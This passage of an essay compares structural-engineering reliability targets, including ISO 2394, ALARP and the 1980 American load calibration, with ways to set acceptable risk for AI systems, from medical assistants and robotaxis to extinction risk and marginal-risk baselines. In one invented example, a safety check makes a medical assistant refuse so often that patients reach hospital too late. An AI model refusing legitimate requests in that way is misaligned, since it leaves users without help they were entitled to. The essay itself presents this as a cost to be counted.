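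ISO 2394 condenses such calculations into three annual values, which Roubos and colleagues report:

| Relative cost of saving lives | Minimum β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3.1 | about 10⁻³ |
| Medium | 3.7 | about 10⁻⁴ |
| Low | 4.2 | about 10⁻⁵ |

These numbers match the JCSS column for minor consequences, but the rows mean something different. JCSS puts a theatre that is very expensive to strengthen in the top row, with a target β of 3.7. But if its collapse would kill hundreds of people, the cost per life saved may still be low, and then the minimum is 4.2.

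### Three other kinds of limit

Even the ISO minimum allows a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 a year where saving lives is expensive. Suppose a night watchman spends a third of his time in such a building and has a 50% chance of dying if it collapses while he is inside. His risk of dying in a collapse is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year. That is about 170 times the limit of 10⁻⁶ a year that many regulators set for the risk to any one person, according to Koessler and colleagues. An individual risk limit protects him whatever it costs, while the Life Quality Index gives him little protection because one watchman adds so little to N_F.

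Some individual limits depend on who is at risk. Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials*, a 2020 report for the American Federal Railroad Administration, recommend limits for trains that carry natural gas. A risk of death below 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year is acceptable for anyone. A higher risk is unacceptable in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Elsewhere, people may face a risk of up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year if the operator shows that further reductions are impracticable and the regulator agrees.

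A societal risk limit caps the chance of an accident that kills many people at once, and the cap gets stricter as the number of deaths rises. For accidents with N or more deaths, the railway report recommends accepting an annual frequency below 10⁻⁵/N and rejecting one above 10⁻³/N. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident with 10 × N deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | Railway proposal, acceptable below | Dutch nuclear limit |
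|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |

In the railway column, an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare, which keeps the expected deaths constant. The ISO criterion follows roughly the same rule. The Dutch limit requires such an accident to be a hundred times as rare, because the regulator considers one disaster with 1,000 deaths worse than 1,000 accidents that each kill one person.

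Ehrhart and colleagues apply their limits to a whole railway route. If they divided the risk by the route's length, a long route could pass and a short one fail even though both had the same expected number of deaths. For the same reason, a cap on AI help with a nerve agent has to cover the whole fleet.

Countries agree much less about societal limits than about individual ones. For 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities from the railway report that range from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁶ a year. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, 10⁻⁶ is acceptable and 10⁻⁴ is unacceptable. The corresponding Swiss figures for fixed installations and tunnels are 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁹. A probability of 10⁻⁷ would be acceptable under the British limit but a hundred times the unacceptable level under the Swiss one. Part of the gap may come from what each limit covers, since a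 limit for one tunnel should be lower than one for many shipments, but the gap is still far wider than the differences between building codes.

The British duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) goes back to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Regulators often combine it with two thresholds, such as the British nuclear regulator's 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ a year. A risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

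ALARP is stricter than the ISO criterion, which requires more safety only until the added cost equals the added benefit. If the SWTP is $2.8 million, the ISO criterion doesn't require a precaution that costs $5 million per life saved. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to take it, because a cost less than twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. Supporters value the constant pressure to improve. Critics find the duty vague and think it leads to excessive caution and holds back innovation.

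### A medical assistant

An AI system that gives medical advice is a fairly easy case, because the people at risk are mostly its users and there are many separate errors to count. Suppose that two million people ask it ten million questions a year. It makes a dangerous error in 1 answer in 100,000, and 1 error in 50 kills someone, because pharmacists, doctors or the users themselves catch most of the others. That makes two deaths a year. The developer considers three precautions, one after another:

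| Precaution | Yearly cost | Lives saved a year | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model checks every answer | $500,000 | 1 | $500,000 |
| Nurses also check the 2% of answers about high-risk drugs | $1 million | 0.72 | $1.4 million |
| Nurses also check all other answers | $49 million | 0.18 | $272 million |

All these figures are invented. With the American SWTP of $2.8 million, the developer must take the first two precautions and can leave out the third. ALARP would give the same result, because the third costs almost a hundred times what the lives it would save are worth by this measure.

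With 0.28 deaths a year remaining, the average user's annual risk of death is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, well below the common individual limit. But somebody with a chronic illness who asks 200 questions a year has a risk of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, and probably more, since sick people ask more dangerous questions. The developer would still have to reduce the risk for those users, such as by sending more of their answers to a nurse.

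The developer also has to count the lives that the assistant saves. Suppose the second model prevents one fatal error but makes the assistant refuse so often that two people go to hospital too late to be saved. The second model then lowers life expectancy, and the Life Quality Index falls even if the check is free. A developer that counts only deaths from wrong answers would miss those two deaths and could add a check that makes the assistant more dangerous.

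National SWTP figures are a problem when one system serves the whole world. At the Malian figure of $48,000, none of the three precautions would be worth taking for users in Mali, so the developer could switch off the second model there and still meet the criterion. Köhler suggests treating the SWTP as what a society is able to pay, which makes sense when a poor country pays for its own bridges. But it is a weak justification for a rich company to give Malians a less safe version to save five cents an answer.

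Koessler and colleagues also list consent as a reason a risk can be acceptable. This reason has some force here, because a user who knows the error rate can decide that the advice is worth the risk, particularly if no doctor is available. It has much less force if the developer never publishes the error rate, or if a hospital uses the assistant without telling its patients.

### People who never agreed

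Now suppose that a model could help someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 strangers. As in the coding example, let each e-fold cut in the yearly probability cost the developer $2 million a year. At the American SWTP, the 1,000 lives count for $2.8 billion, so the highest probability that the criterion accepts is

$2 million / $2.8 billion ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁴ a year

The railway proposal would set the limit at 10⁻⁶ for the same number of deaths, which is 700 times stricter. The Swiss figure of 10⁻¹¹ is 70 million times stricter. If each further cut by a factor of e cost the same, which is unlikely, the developer could reach 10⁻⁶ for another $13 million a year.

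There is good reason to prefer the stricter limits here. The ISO criterion treats society as a single decision-maker that both pays for safety and enjoys the benefits. This is roughly true of buildings, because almost everyone lives and works in them. But when a model can assist an attack, its developer and their customers get most of the benefit, and the victims may live in a country where nobody uses the model.

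People also seem to demand more protection from such risks. Straub and colleagues report that studies of actual behaviour broadly confirm their $2 million, but that some find much higher amounts. They suspect that people dread events that they can't control or that kill many at once, and they call this dread disproportionate. That description fits an air passenger who worries more about flying than about driving to the airport, but it fits the strangers less well because they can't avoid or refuse the risk.

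A developer can't ask everyone in the world for permission. Koessler and colleagues mention that regulators could, as a practical substitute, hold public consultations when they set a threshold. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose it, since the harm falls on outsiders. But a consultation in one country leaves out people in every other country, who make up most of those affected by a model available worldwide.

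### Human extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has proposed a limit on the acceptable chance of extinction from AI. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes him as saying that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. In pre-trial testimony in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Russell put the acceptable range closer to 1 in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He also said that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers.

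Russell concludes that current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The heads of AI companies whom Whitworth cites estimated the risk at between 10% and 25%, but didn't say over what period. A 10% risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year if spread over a century, but about 1 in 100 a year if spread over a decade.

The reasoning from a meltdown to extinction is loose, because it makes the limit only 10 to 100 times stricter for a loss millions of times larger. Extending the societal limits to 8 billion deaths gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year under the railway proposal and 2 × 10⁻²³ under the Dutch rule. Nobody wrote those rules for such a case, and a limit so far below the natural risk of extinction would have little practical meaning. The comparison with asteroids is the better argument for Russell's figure. It amounts to a principle that AI shouldn't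 add much to the extinction risk people already face.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In its first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. At that value, the 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so the 10% gain is worth it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with what they consume. Once it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the risk cancels out the 10% gain, and they should stop using the AI.

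How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a total extinction risk of 1 in 3. If the coefficient is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all.

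Jones's second model has a single gamble at the beginning. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking for 10% growth, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Growth only | Growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2, the company heads' estimates of 10% to 25% are far too high without the medical advances but low enough with them, so whether to go ahead would depend on a guess about future medicine. Giving more weight to the future doesn't settle the matter either. In a version where AI makes consumption infinite, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% without the medical advances and raises it from 30% to 91% with them. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up" and doesn't claim to give an exact answer.

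The Life Quality Index is no more stable, because it prices small changes in risk. The American SWTP equals 66 years of GDP per person, so saving everyone from certain death at that price would take the country's entire output for 66 years. Even a 1% risk may be too large for the method. At the $10 million per life used in Jones's later paper on safety spending, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

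The largest uncertainty is what the loss includes. Jones's later model has a term for the welfare of future generations, which he sets to zero in his main calculation because choosing a value raises hard philosophical questions. To see how much this matters, suppose that each e-fold cut in the yearly extinction risk costs the world $10 billion a year, and apply the same formula as for the attack:

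| What counts as lost | Value of the loss | Highest yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people at the Malian SWTP | $384 trillion | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 billion people at the American SWTP | $22,700 trillion | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The same, plus 1,000 times as many future people | $22.7 million trillion | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The answers differ by a factor of about 60,000, and no test of an AI system could narrow the range. For an ordinary building, an error of a factor of two in the SWTP changes the minimum β by less than 0.2, so a committee can tolerate the disagreement.

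An argument from consent avoids the pricing. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's warning about the companies' gamble, and in Whitworth's interview Russell challenges anyone's right to risk extinction "without asking us". Jones's medical case suggests the reply that people who will die of cancer without AI have not agreed to a delay. But if AI arrives late, many people die as they would have anyway, and humanity continues. Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people see a difference, and that counting it could lower the acceptable risk.

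An acceptable probability of extinction is still worth stating. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they develop or release a system. A company head who believes the risk of extinction is 10% and continues has accepted that risk. Leaving the figure out of the company's policy protects nobody, and publishing it would at least let other people dispute it.

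Koessler and colleagues also see that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The temptation is especially strong with extinction, because no past cases could contradict a low estimate. Russell says the risk is very hard to estimate, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. His limit would still be useful without a precise estimate. Even if 1 in 100 million a year is too strict and the limit were made a thousand times looser, a company whose own head expects a 10% risk over the century would be about a hundred times above it.

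## Accepted practice as the baseline

Calibration to earlier codes bases the target on the reliability of designs already in use. It requires data on loads and strengths, but not an interest rate or a monetary value for a human life.

### The American calibration of 1980

In the 1970s, groups of American engineers were drafting separate probability-based rules for each material. According to NIST, each group might have chosen its own loads, and the rules would then have conflicted in any building that mixes materials, as most do. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood brought in Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell to work out a common set of loads. The four published the result in 1980 as *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a report of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST).

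They first collected statistics on loads and strengths and calculated β for members that just met the codes of the day. These are typical values over fifty years for members that carry the building's own weight and an ordinary floor load:

| Member | β |
|---|---|
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship | 7.4 |
| The same wall, uninspected | 4.7 |
| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam | 3.6 |
| Steel column | 2.8 to 3.1 |
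| Reinforced concrete beam, bending | 2.8 |
| Steel beam, bending | 2.5 |
| Glued laminated timber beam | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Concrete beam with minimum steel, shear | 2.0 |

Taken literally, the failure probabilities range from 1 in 44 to less than 1 in 10 trillion, and no committee intended such differences.

The four then added wind and earthquakes, and β fell. Where wind was the main load, it was about 2. One reason was that the codes let engineers raise the permitted stress by a third when wind entered the calculation, since the worst wind and the fullest floors rarely coincide. For earthquakes, a typical steel beam had a β of 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles. The targets stayed close to these findings:

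| Loads | Target β | Failure probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Own weight plus floor load or snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| Own weight, floor load and wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Own weight, floor load and earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

The permitted failure probability is thirty times as high for earthquakes as for snow, but the four researchers weren't sure the gap was real. For example, cladding and neighbouring members help carry wind loads, and the calculation ignored that help. Because buildings didn't seem to suffer from the lower reliability values, the researchers kept them and asked the profession to justify the gap or close it, rather than settling the matter themselves.

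The next step was to find load factors that would reproduce the targets. For each typical design i, the four calculated the strength Rᵢ* that would meet the target exactly and the strength Rᵢ that a trial set of factors would give. They then looked for the factors with the smallest

Σ pᵢ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ*)²

where pᵢ is a weight for how common the design is. For steel, the largest weight went to members whose floor load is twice their own weight, and for reinforced concrete to members whose floor load is half of it. The weights were estimates without much data behind them. The formula also treats a design that is too weak as no worse than one that is equally too strong, although weakness usually costs more.

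For floors, the result was

φR ≥ 1.2D + 1.6L

where D is the structure's own weight, L is the floor load, and φ is a factor below 1 that reduces the strength R. The numbers are partly a compromise. The best factor for D was about 1.1, but the four doubted that engineers would accept one so low and fixed it at 1.2. The best factor for L was then 2.1 for steel beams, 1.6 for one grade of reinforced concrete and 4.1 for some brick walls. They chose 1.6 for everything, so that a designer could use one set of loads for a whole building. For earthquakes, they pooled Boston and Los Angeles to get a single factor.

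Finally, they drew charts that let each materials committee choose its own φ, and thus its own β. The masonry committee could therefore keep its β far above 3.0.

The calibration mainly reduced differences in safety between heavy and light structures. A single factor of safety applies the same margin to a tonne of concrete slab as to a tonne of snow, even though engineers can predict the slab's weight far better. Heavy roofs had therefore been safer than light ones. The new factors slightly lowered the required strength of structures that mostly carry their own weight and slightly raised it for those that mostly carry snow or people. Differences between materials and between kinds of load largely remained. The calibration was meant to keep designs "essentially the same", because codes should change cautiously. According to NIST, the factors entered the American load standard in 1982 and hardly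 changed over the next two decades.

### Why old buildings should count

Calibration sets the reliability required of new buildings to match that of old ones. This works if the old designs rarely failed, if the public tolerated the failures that did occur, and if the new designs resemble the old ones. Each of these assumptions can be challenged.

A good record shows that designs weren't much too weak, but it can't show whether they were stronger than necessary. Brick walls with a β of 5 would have had practically the same record as walls with a β of 7.4, at a lower cost. The record also doesn't cover events that haven't happened yet, such as a strong earthquake in modern Boston. When a strong earthquake struck San Fernando in 1971, the psychiatric unit of a hospital collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that buildings had no problems with earthquakes.

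The claim that the public tolerated the old failure rate is weaker still, because hardly anybody knew what it was. Vrouwenvelder's list of targets published around 1985 includes fifty-year reliability indices of 3.0 for the United States and 3.8 for Germany. Different assumptions may explain part of the gap, but taken at face value, the American target allows nearly twenty times as many failures. People in both countries went on using their buildings, so a committee can't tell from public tolerance which target is right.

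Road deaths are a harder case because people know about them. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives the American toll for 2024 as 39,254, or 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, and describes human driving as a mass-casualty system that society has normalised. Many people drive because they have no other way to get to work, so their driving is only weak evidence that they consent to the risk, but it is still evidence. Building codes did change when disasters made the public think that buildings were too dangerous. *Current Safety Acceptance Criteria in Codes and Standards* recommends reviewing acceptance criteria periodically, which would at least stop one generation's tolerance for risk from binding the next.

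The National Bureau of Standards report illustrates what can happen when a new design does not resemble the old ones, using a tall structure that relies on its own weight to resist the wind. At one point near the base, the weight compresses the material by 400 pounds per square inch and the wind pulls on it with 500, leaving a tension of 100. The material can take 200, so the factor of safety is 2. But if the wind load rises by only 20%, to 600, the tension reaches 200 and the material fails. Engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England. The old rule had worked well in buildings where weight and other loads push the same way, but that record contained no evidence of the danger to the towers.

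For the same reason, the four engineers limited their factors to buildings and similar structures, and excluded traffic on bridges and pressure surges in nuclear reactors.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to carry no more total risk than an equivalent existing one. Because the rule applies to the total, a new train may carry more risk from one kind of accident if it carries correspondingly less from others.

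AI systems often have no older system to match, but many take over work that people have long done. Of this work, driving has the best records. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, compares human drivers with its own cars, which had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It takes data on its own crashes from reports that the federal road safety regulator requires, and calculates human crash rates from police records and mileage data for the same areas. It leaves out freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, it also adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and rates the severity of each by the worst injury to anyone involved.

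Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death over that distance. Waymo had about three, or 95% fewer. Crashes with any injury fell by 82%, from 3.77 to 0.67 per million miles. The reduction varied by type:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
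| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of human drivers' crashes and almost half of Waymo's, but that doesn't mean Waymo's cars have more of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a crash type that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of crashes, so one that falls by less becomes a larger share. It also summarises an earlier comparison, over 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes. The reduction has hardly changed since then, although the distance has grown almost fortyfold.

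Waymo did this analysis itself, and The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes an expert who had not yet seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has now made its own comparison. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers in four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's figures for crashes of all kinds as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

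Crash reporting is uneven, mostly to Waymo's disadvantage. According to IIHS, companies testing driverless cars in California must report damage of any amount, while human drivers typically report a crash to the police only when damage exceeds $1,000. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

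The gaps in coverage matter more. The comparison includes no freeway driving and almost no snow, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It gives no separate result for deaths because, at the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three over this distance, too few for a comparison. The figures also combine every version of the software, so years of good driving by earlier versions could mask a dangerous flaw in the latest one.

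### Which human driver?

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. New international rules set a higher standard. A United Nations forum approved them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft requires an automated system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One version is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

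Nobody has a crash rate for the competent and careful driver, because there are no data on how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Waymo uses a model of such a driver to test how well its software avoids collisions, but can't build a comparable benchmark from road data. A proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept and does not treat any approach as better than another. The European Union also relies partly on documents from manufacturers to show that a driverless vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Two companies could therefore both claim to match the careful driver and mean different levels of safety.

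On city streets, Waymo's cars are probably safer than human drivers whether the baseline is average or careful drivers. Careful drivers would do better than Waymo only if their injury crash rate were less than a fifth of the average. An insurance study that Waymo cites also used a stricter baseline, people driving recent cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for those in newer cars.

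The choice would matter for a system that is only slightly safer than average. If every car in America drove as well as people do now, about 1 person in 8,700 would still die on the roads each year, more than a hundred times the common individual limit of 1 in a million. The argument for allowing such a system anyway is that people will die while we wait for a safer one. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study that compared deploying slightly safer cars early with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early deployment prevented more harm. When the baseline is as dangerous as driving, "at least as good" makes much more sense as a condition for starting deployment than as a permanent target.

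### When nobody knows the human error rate

Triage errors in a hospital emergency department are harder to count than crashes, which leave a wreck and often a police report. A triage nurse decides who needs a doctor at once and who can wait, and a mistake may leave no trace. A patient sent to the waiting room with early sepsis may go home and turn up at another hospital, and rushing in a patient who could have waited looks like caution. The error rate also depends on who defines an error. In an invented example, hospital records might show that nurses wrongly make 1% of patients wait, counting only those who later needed intensive care, while a panel of doctors reading the same files might put the figure at 4%. An AI system with an error rate of 2% would fail if the baseline came from the records and pass if it came from the panel.

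The hospital can avoid the problem by having the nurses and the AI assess the same 10,000 patients and checking only the cases where they disagree. Suppose they agree on 9,000, and a panel follows up the other 1,000 and finds the AI right in 600 cases and the nurses in 400. Any errors among the 9,000 are common to both, so the AI makes 200 fewer errors overall, even though nobody knows the total for either.

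That satisfies an at-least-as-good rule, provided the AI's mistakes aren't more dangerous than the nurses', but it doesn't show whether the AI meets a target failure probability, because the 9,000 shared decisions might contain ten errors or a thousand. An AI trained on nurses' past decisions would probably repeat many of their errors, and comparing it with nurses would not reveal them.

### Marginal risk

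The most dangerous abilities of a frontier model, such as help with a biological weapon, have no human job as a comparison. Developers can instead estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues suggest a sample threshold for cybercrime in this form. The baseline might be the developer's previous model, a competitor's model or a world without AI, and this choice can change whether the same system looks harmless or alarming.

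Suppose the yearly probability of a successful biological attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and each new model raises it by 10%. Suppose also that a developer accepts any model that raises the risk by no more than 10% over the previous model.

| Release | Yearly probability | Increase over the previous model | Increase over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 1.6 in 1,000 | 10% | 61% |
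| 10th | 2.6 in 1,000 | 10% | 159% |
| 20th | 6.7 in 1,000 | 10% | 573% |

Every release passes, and the risk ends up almost seven times as high. If the developer's tests can detect only increases above 20%, the developer will honestly report each time that the new model adds no measurable risk. GAMAB would have ruled out the first release, because it allows no increase in total risk.

Even a baseline without AI is hard to keep constant. One way to measure it is to give a control group a difficult task and let them use only an ordinary search engine. But search engines now show AI-written answers, so the control group's results improve from year to year, and the measured effect of a new model shrinks.

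Structural codes can also drift in small steps. Ellingwood notes in the NIST account that the factor of safety has generally fallen over the past century. Better steel and calculations may well justify the decline, but the old factors didn't show how much risk each reduction added. Once the committee had written down a β of 3.0, later committees could check proposals against a fixed number instead of the latest buildings.

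A baseline that includes competitors' models can also leave risk uncounted. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and releasing either one would raise the yearly probability of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Releasing both would also raise it to 3 in 1,000, because an attacker needs only one model. Each company can correctly say that its model adds no risk as long as the other's is available. If both release their models on that basis, neither counts the additional 2 in 1,000.

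*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a standard process in which an organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later compares its risk estimates with them. The paper warns that emerging safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management. A baseline that rises with every release is an example, because it loosens the criterion without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

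The argument for marginal risk is that a release decision should depend on how much the release changes the total risk, because a developer cannot withdraw textbooks from libraries or a competitor's model from the internet. If the total risk is already 3 in 1,000, an absolute limit of 1 in 1,000 would forbid every further release, including models that add no risk. Forbidding a release could even do harm, if a cautious company's customers moved to a rival with weaker safeguards or if the model would have helped laboratories detect an attack early.

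This is a good argument about a single release, but a company controls more than that. It can add up the risk from all its models since a fixed date, which would have shown the growth in the table. It can also calculate the added risk if every competitor followed the same rule, which is 2 in 1,000 in the example of the two companies. Its own release also becomes part of everyone else's baseline, and stays there permanently if it publishes the model's weights, because people keep their copies.

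A regulator, unlike a developer, can limit the total risk that all developers add. Aviation regulators set this kind of limit when they divided a total accident rate among failure conditions. An AI regulator could give each developer a fixed yearly allowance of added risk, measured from a dated baseline and covering all its models. Marginal risk would then be the share of the allowance that a new model uses. Dividing the total would be much harder than in aviation, where one manufacturer designs the whole aircraft. AI companies compete, new ones keep appearing, and a model published abroad could use up the total before any domestic developer had released anything.

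## What the calculated probability leaves out

The failure probabilities in structural codes are nominal, meaning engineers calculate them within an agreed model that leaves out some causes of failure. JCSS excludes failures due to human error, ignorance or non-structural causes. It relies on quality assurance, such as supervision of the design and the building site, to prevent gross errors. An office building whose calculated failure probability meets the target of 1 in 100,000 a year may be far more likely to fail if the contractor has left out some of the steel.

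A gross error can make the original calculation irrelevant. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, gives the example of a structure whose steel has an average strength of 380 newtons per square millimetre, with a standard deviation of 25. The load produces an average stress of 230, with a standard deviation of 43. This gives a reliability index, β, of 3.0 and a failure probability of 1.3 in 1,000. If the builder mistakenly uses a weaker grade of steel that averages 280, β drops to 1.0 and the failure probability rises to about 1 in 6.

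If this mix-up happens on 1 site in 100, the average failure probability across all sites is 2.9 in 1,000, more than twice the calculated value. Over half of the failures happen on the 1% of sites with the wrong steel.

### Calculated and observed collapses

*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reports that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. Thoft-Christensen describes a study of 120 building failures in which over 60% were due to inexperienced staff. Calculated failure probabilities exclude such errors, so one might expect structures to collapse much more often than calculated.

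Mostly they don't. Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, compared the median of published failure probabilities with the median observed collapse frequency for several types of structure. These are some of his annual figures:

| Structure | Calculated | Observed | Calculated ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 |
| Tunnels | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 |
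| Bridges | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 |
| Dams | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 |
| Nuclear power plants | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 |

One reason is that the calculation counts a failure whenever the load exceeds the strength at one point of one member, and the building may well remain standing. Design formulas also contain conservative assumptions, which Köhler calls "hidden safety". If human error causes 60% to 90% of building collapses, the other causes bring down only about 0.3 to 1.3 buildings in a million each year, between a thirtieth and an eighth of the calculated value. The calculation's overstatement of these other causes partly cancels its omission of human error, which causes most collapses.

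The values behind the medians also vary widely. Proske and Schmid (2022) collected 21 studies of buildings in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* and found annual failure probabilities from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹. The table's figures for buildings exclude earthquakes and floods. Including them would raise the observed frequency by a factor of 3 to 20.

For bridges, the main omission is water. *Retrospective Analysis of Hydraulic Bridge Collapse*, a 2019 study of American bridges, attributes 55% of collapses to hydraulic causes, which bring down about 1 bridge in 8,500 a year. A river can wash away the soil under a foundation, however strong the beams are. Engineers assess this danger, but Bridgeweb, a trade publication, reports that American assessments generally assume that a bridge may collapse in a once-in-a-century flood. Researchers from Stanford and Virginia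 Tech found that this assumption understates the risk, because other river conditions can also bring bridges down.

Buildings in some developing countries collapse far more often than the worldwide average. Proske and Schmid note that people often blame human error and poor training. If this explanation is right, the safety concept behind modern codes would only partly apply there, because it assumes that competent people design the buildings. Countries that use the same code can end up with quite different levels of safety.

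Lack of knowledge now rarely causes structures to collapse, but it can do so again when engineers build new kinds of structure. Proske cites research in which it explained more than half of bridge collapses before 1900 and almost none today. French engineers built more than 200 cable bridges within a few years after 1830, and the boom ended in 1850 when the Basse-Chaîne bridge collapsed and killed over 200 people. More recently, a wooden bridge collapsed at Tretten in Norway, and the authorities closed 14 others as a precaution. In this respect, AI systems are more like the French bridges of the 1840s than like a modern office block.

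### Why the omission need not spoil the design

Köhler argues that leaving out gross errors can still lead to the right design, because the optimum depends only on how much the failure probability falls as spending rises. Suppose, for example, that gross errors add 1 in 10,000 to the annual failure probability of the €20 million building from the cost example, however strong it is. A failure costs €80 million, so the errors add €8,000 a year to the expected cost of every design.

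| Strength factor p | Yearly cost without errors | Yearly cost with errors | Failure probability without errors | Failure probability with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | €94,000 | €102,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3.5 | €75,700 | €83,700 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4.0 | €81,000 | €89,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The middle design is still the cheapest, although its true failure probability is more than twice the calculated one.

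Extra strength does help a little against some errors. Thoft-Christensen analyzed a case in which errors weaken the structure by various amounts. If fewer than 2% of structures had an error, the best strength hardly changed. At 5%, moderate errors raised it markedly, but ignoring them would increase the expected total cost by at most 15%. He concludes that engineers can often decide how much to spend on preventing errors separately from how strong to make the structure. Most of the failures he considers would have happened even with slightly larger safety factors, so he would spend relatively more on checking and inspection.

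Köhler's argument also applies to the ISO minimum for life safety, which depends on the same slope. It doesn't apply to limits on total risk, such as the common individual limit of 10⁻⁶ a year. A regulator who enforces such a limit has to count deaths from collapses caused by errors, such as a misread drawing, as well as those caused by storms.
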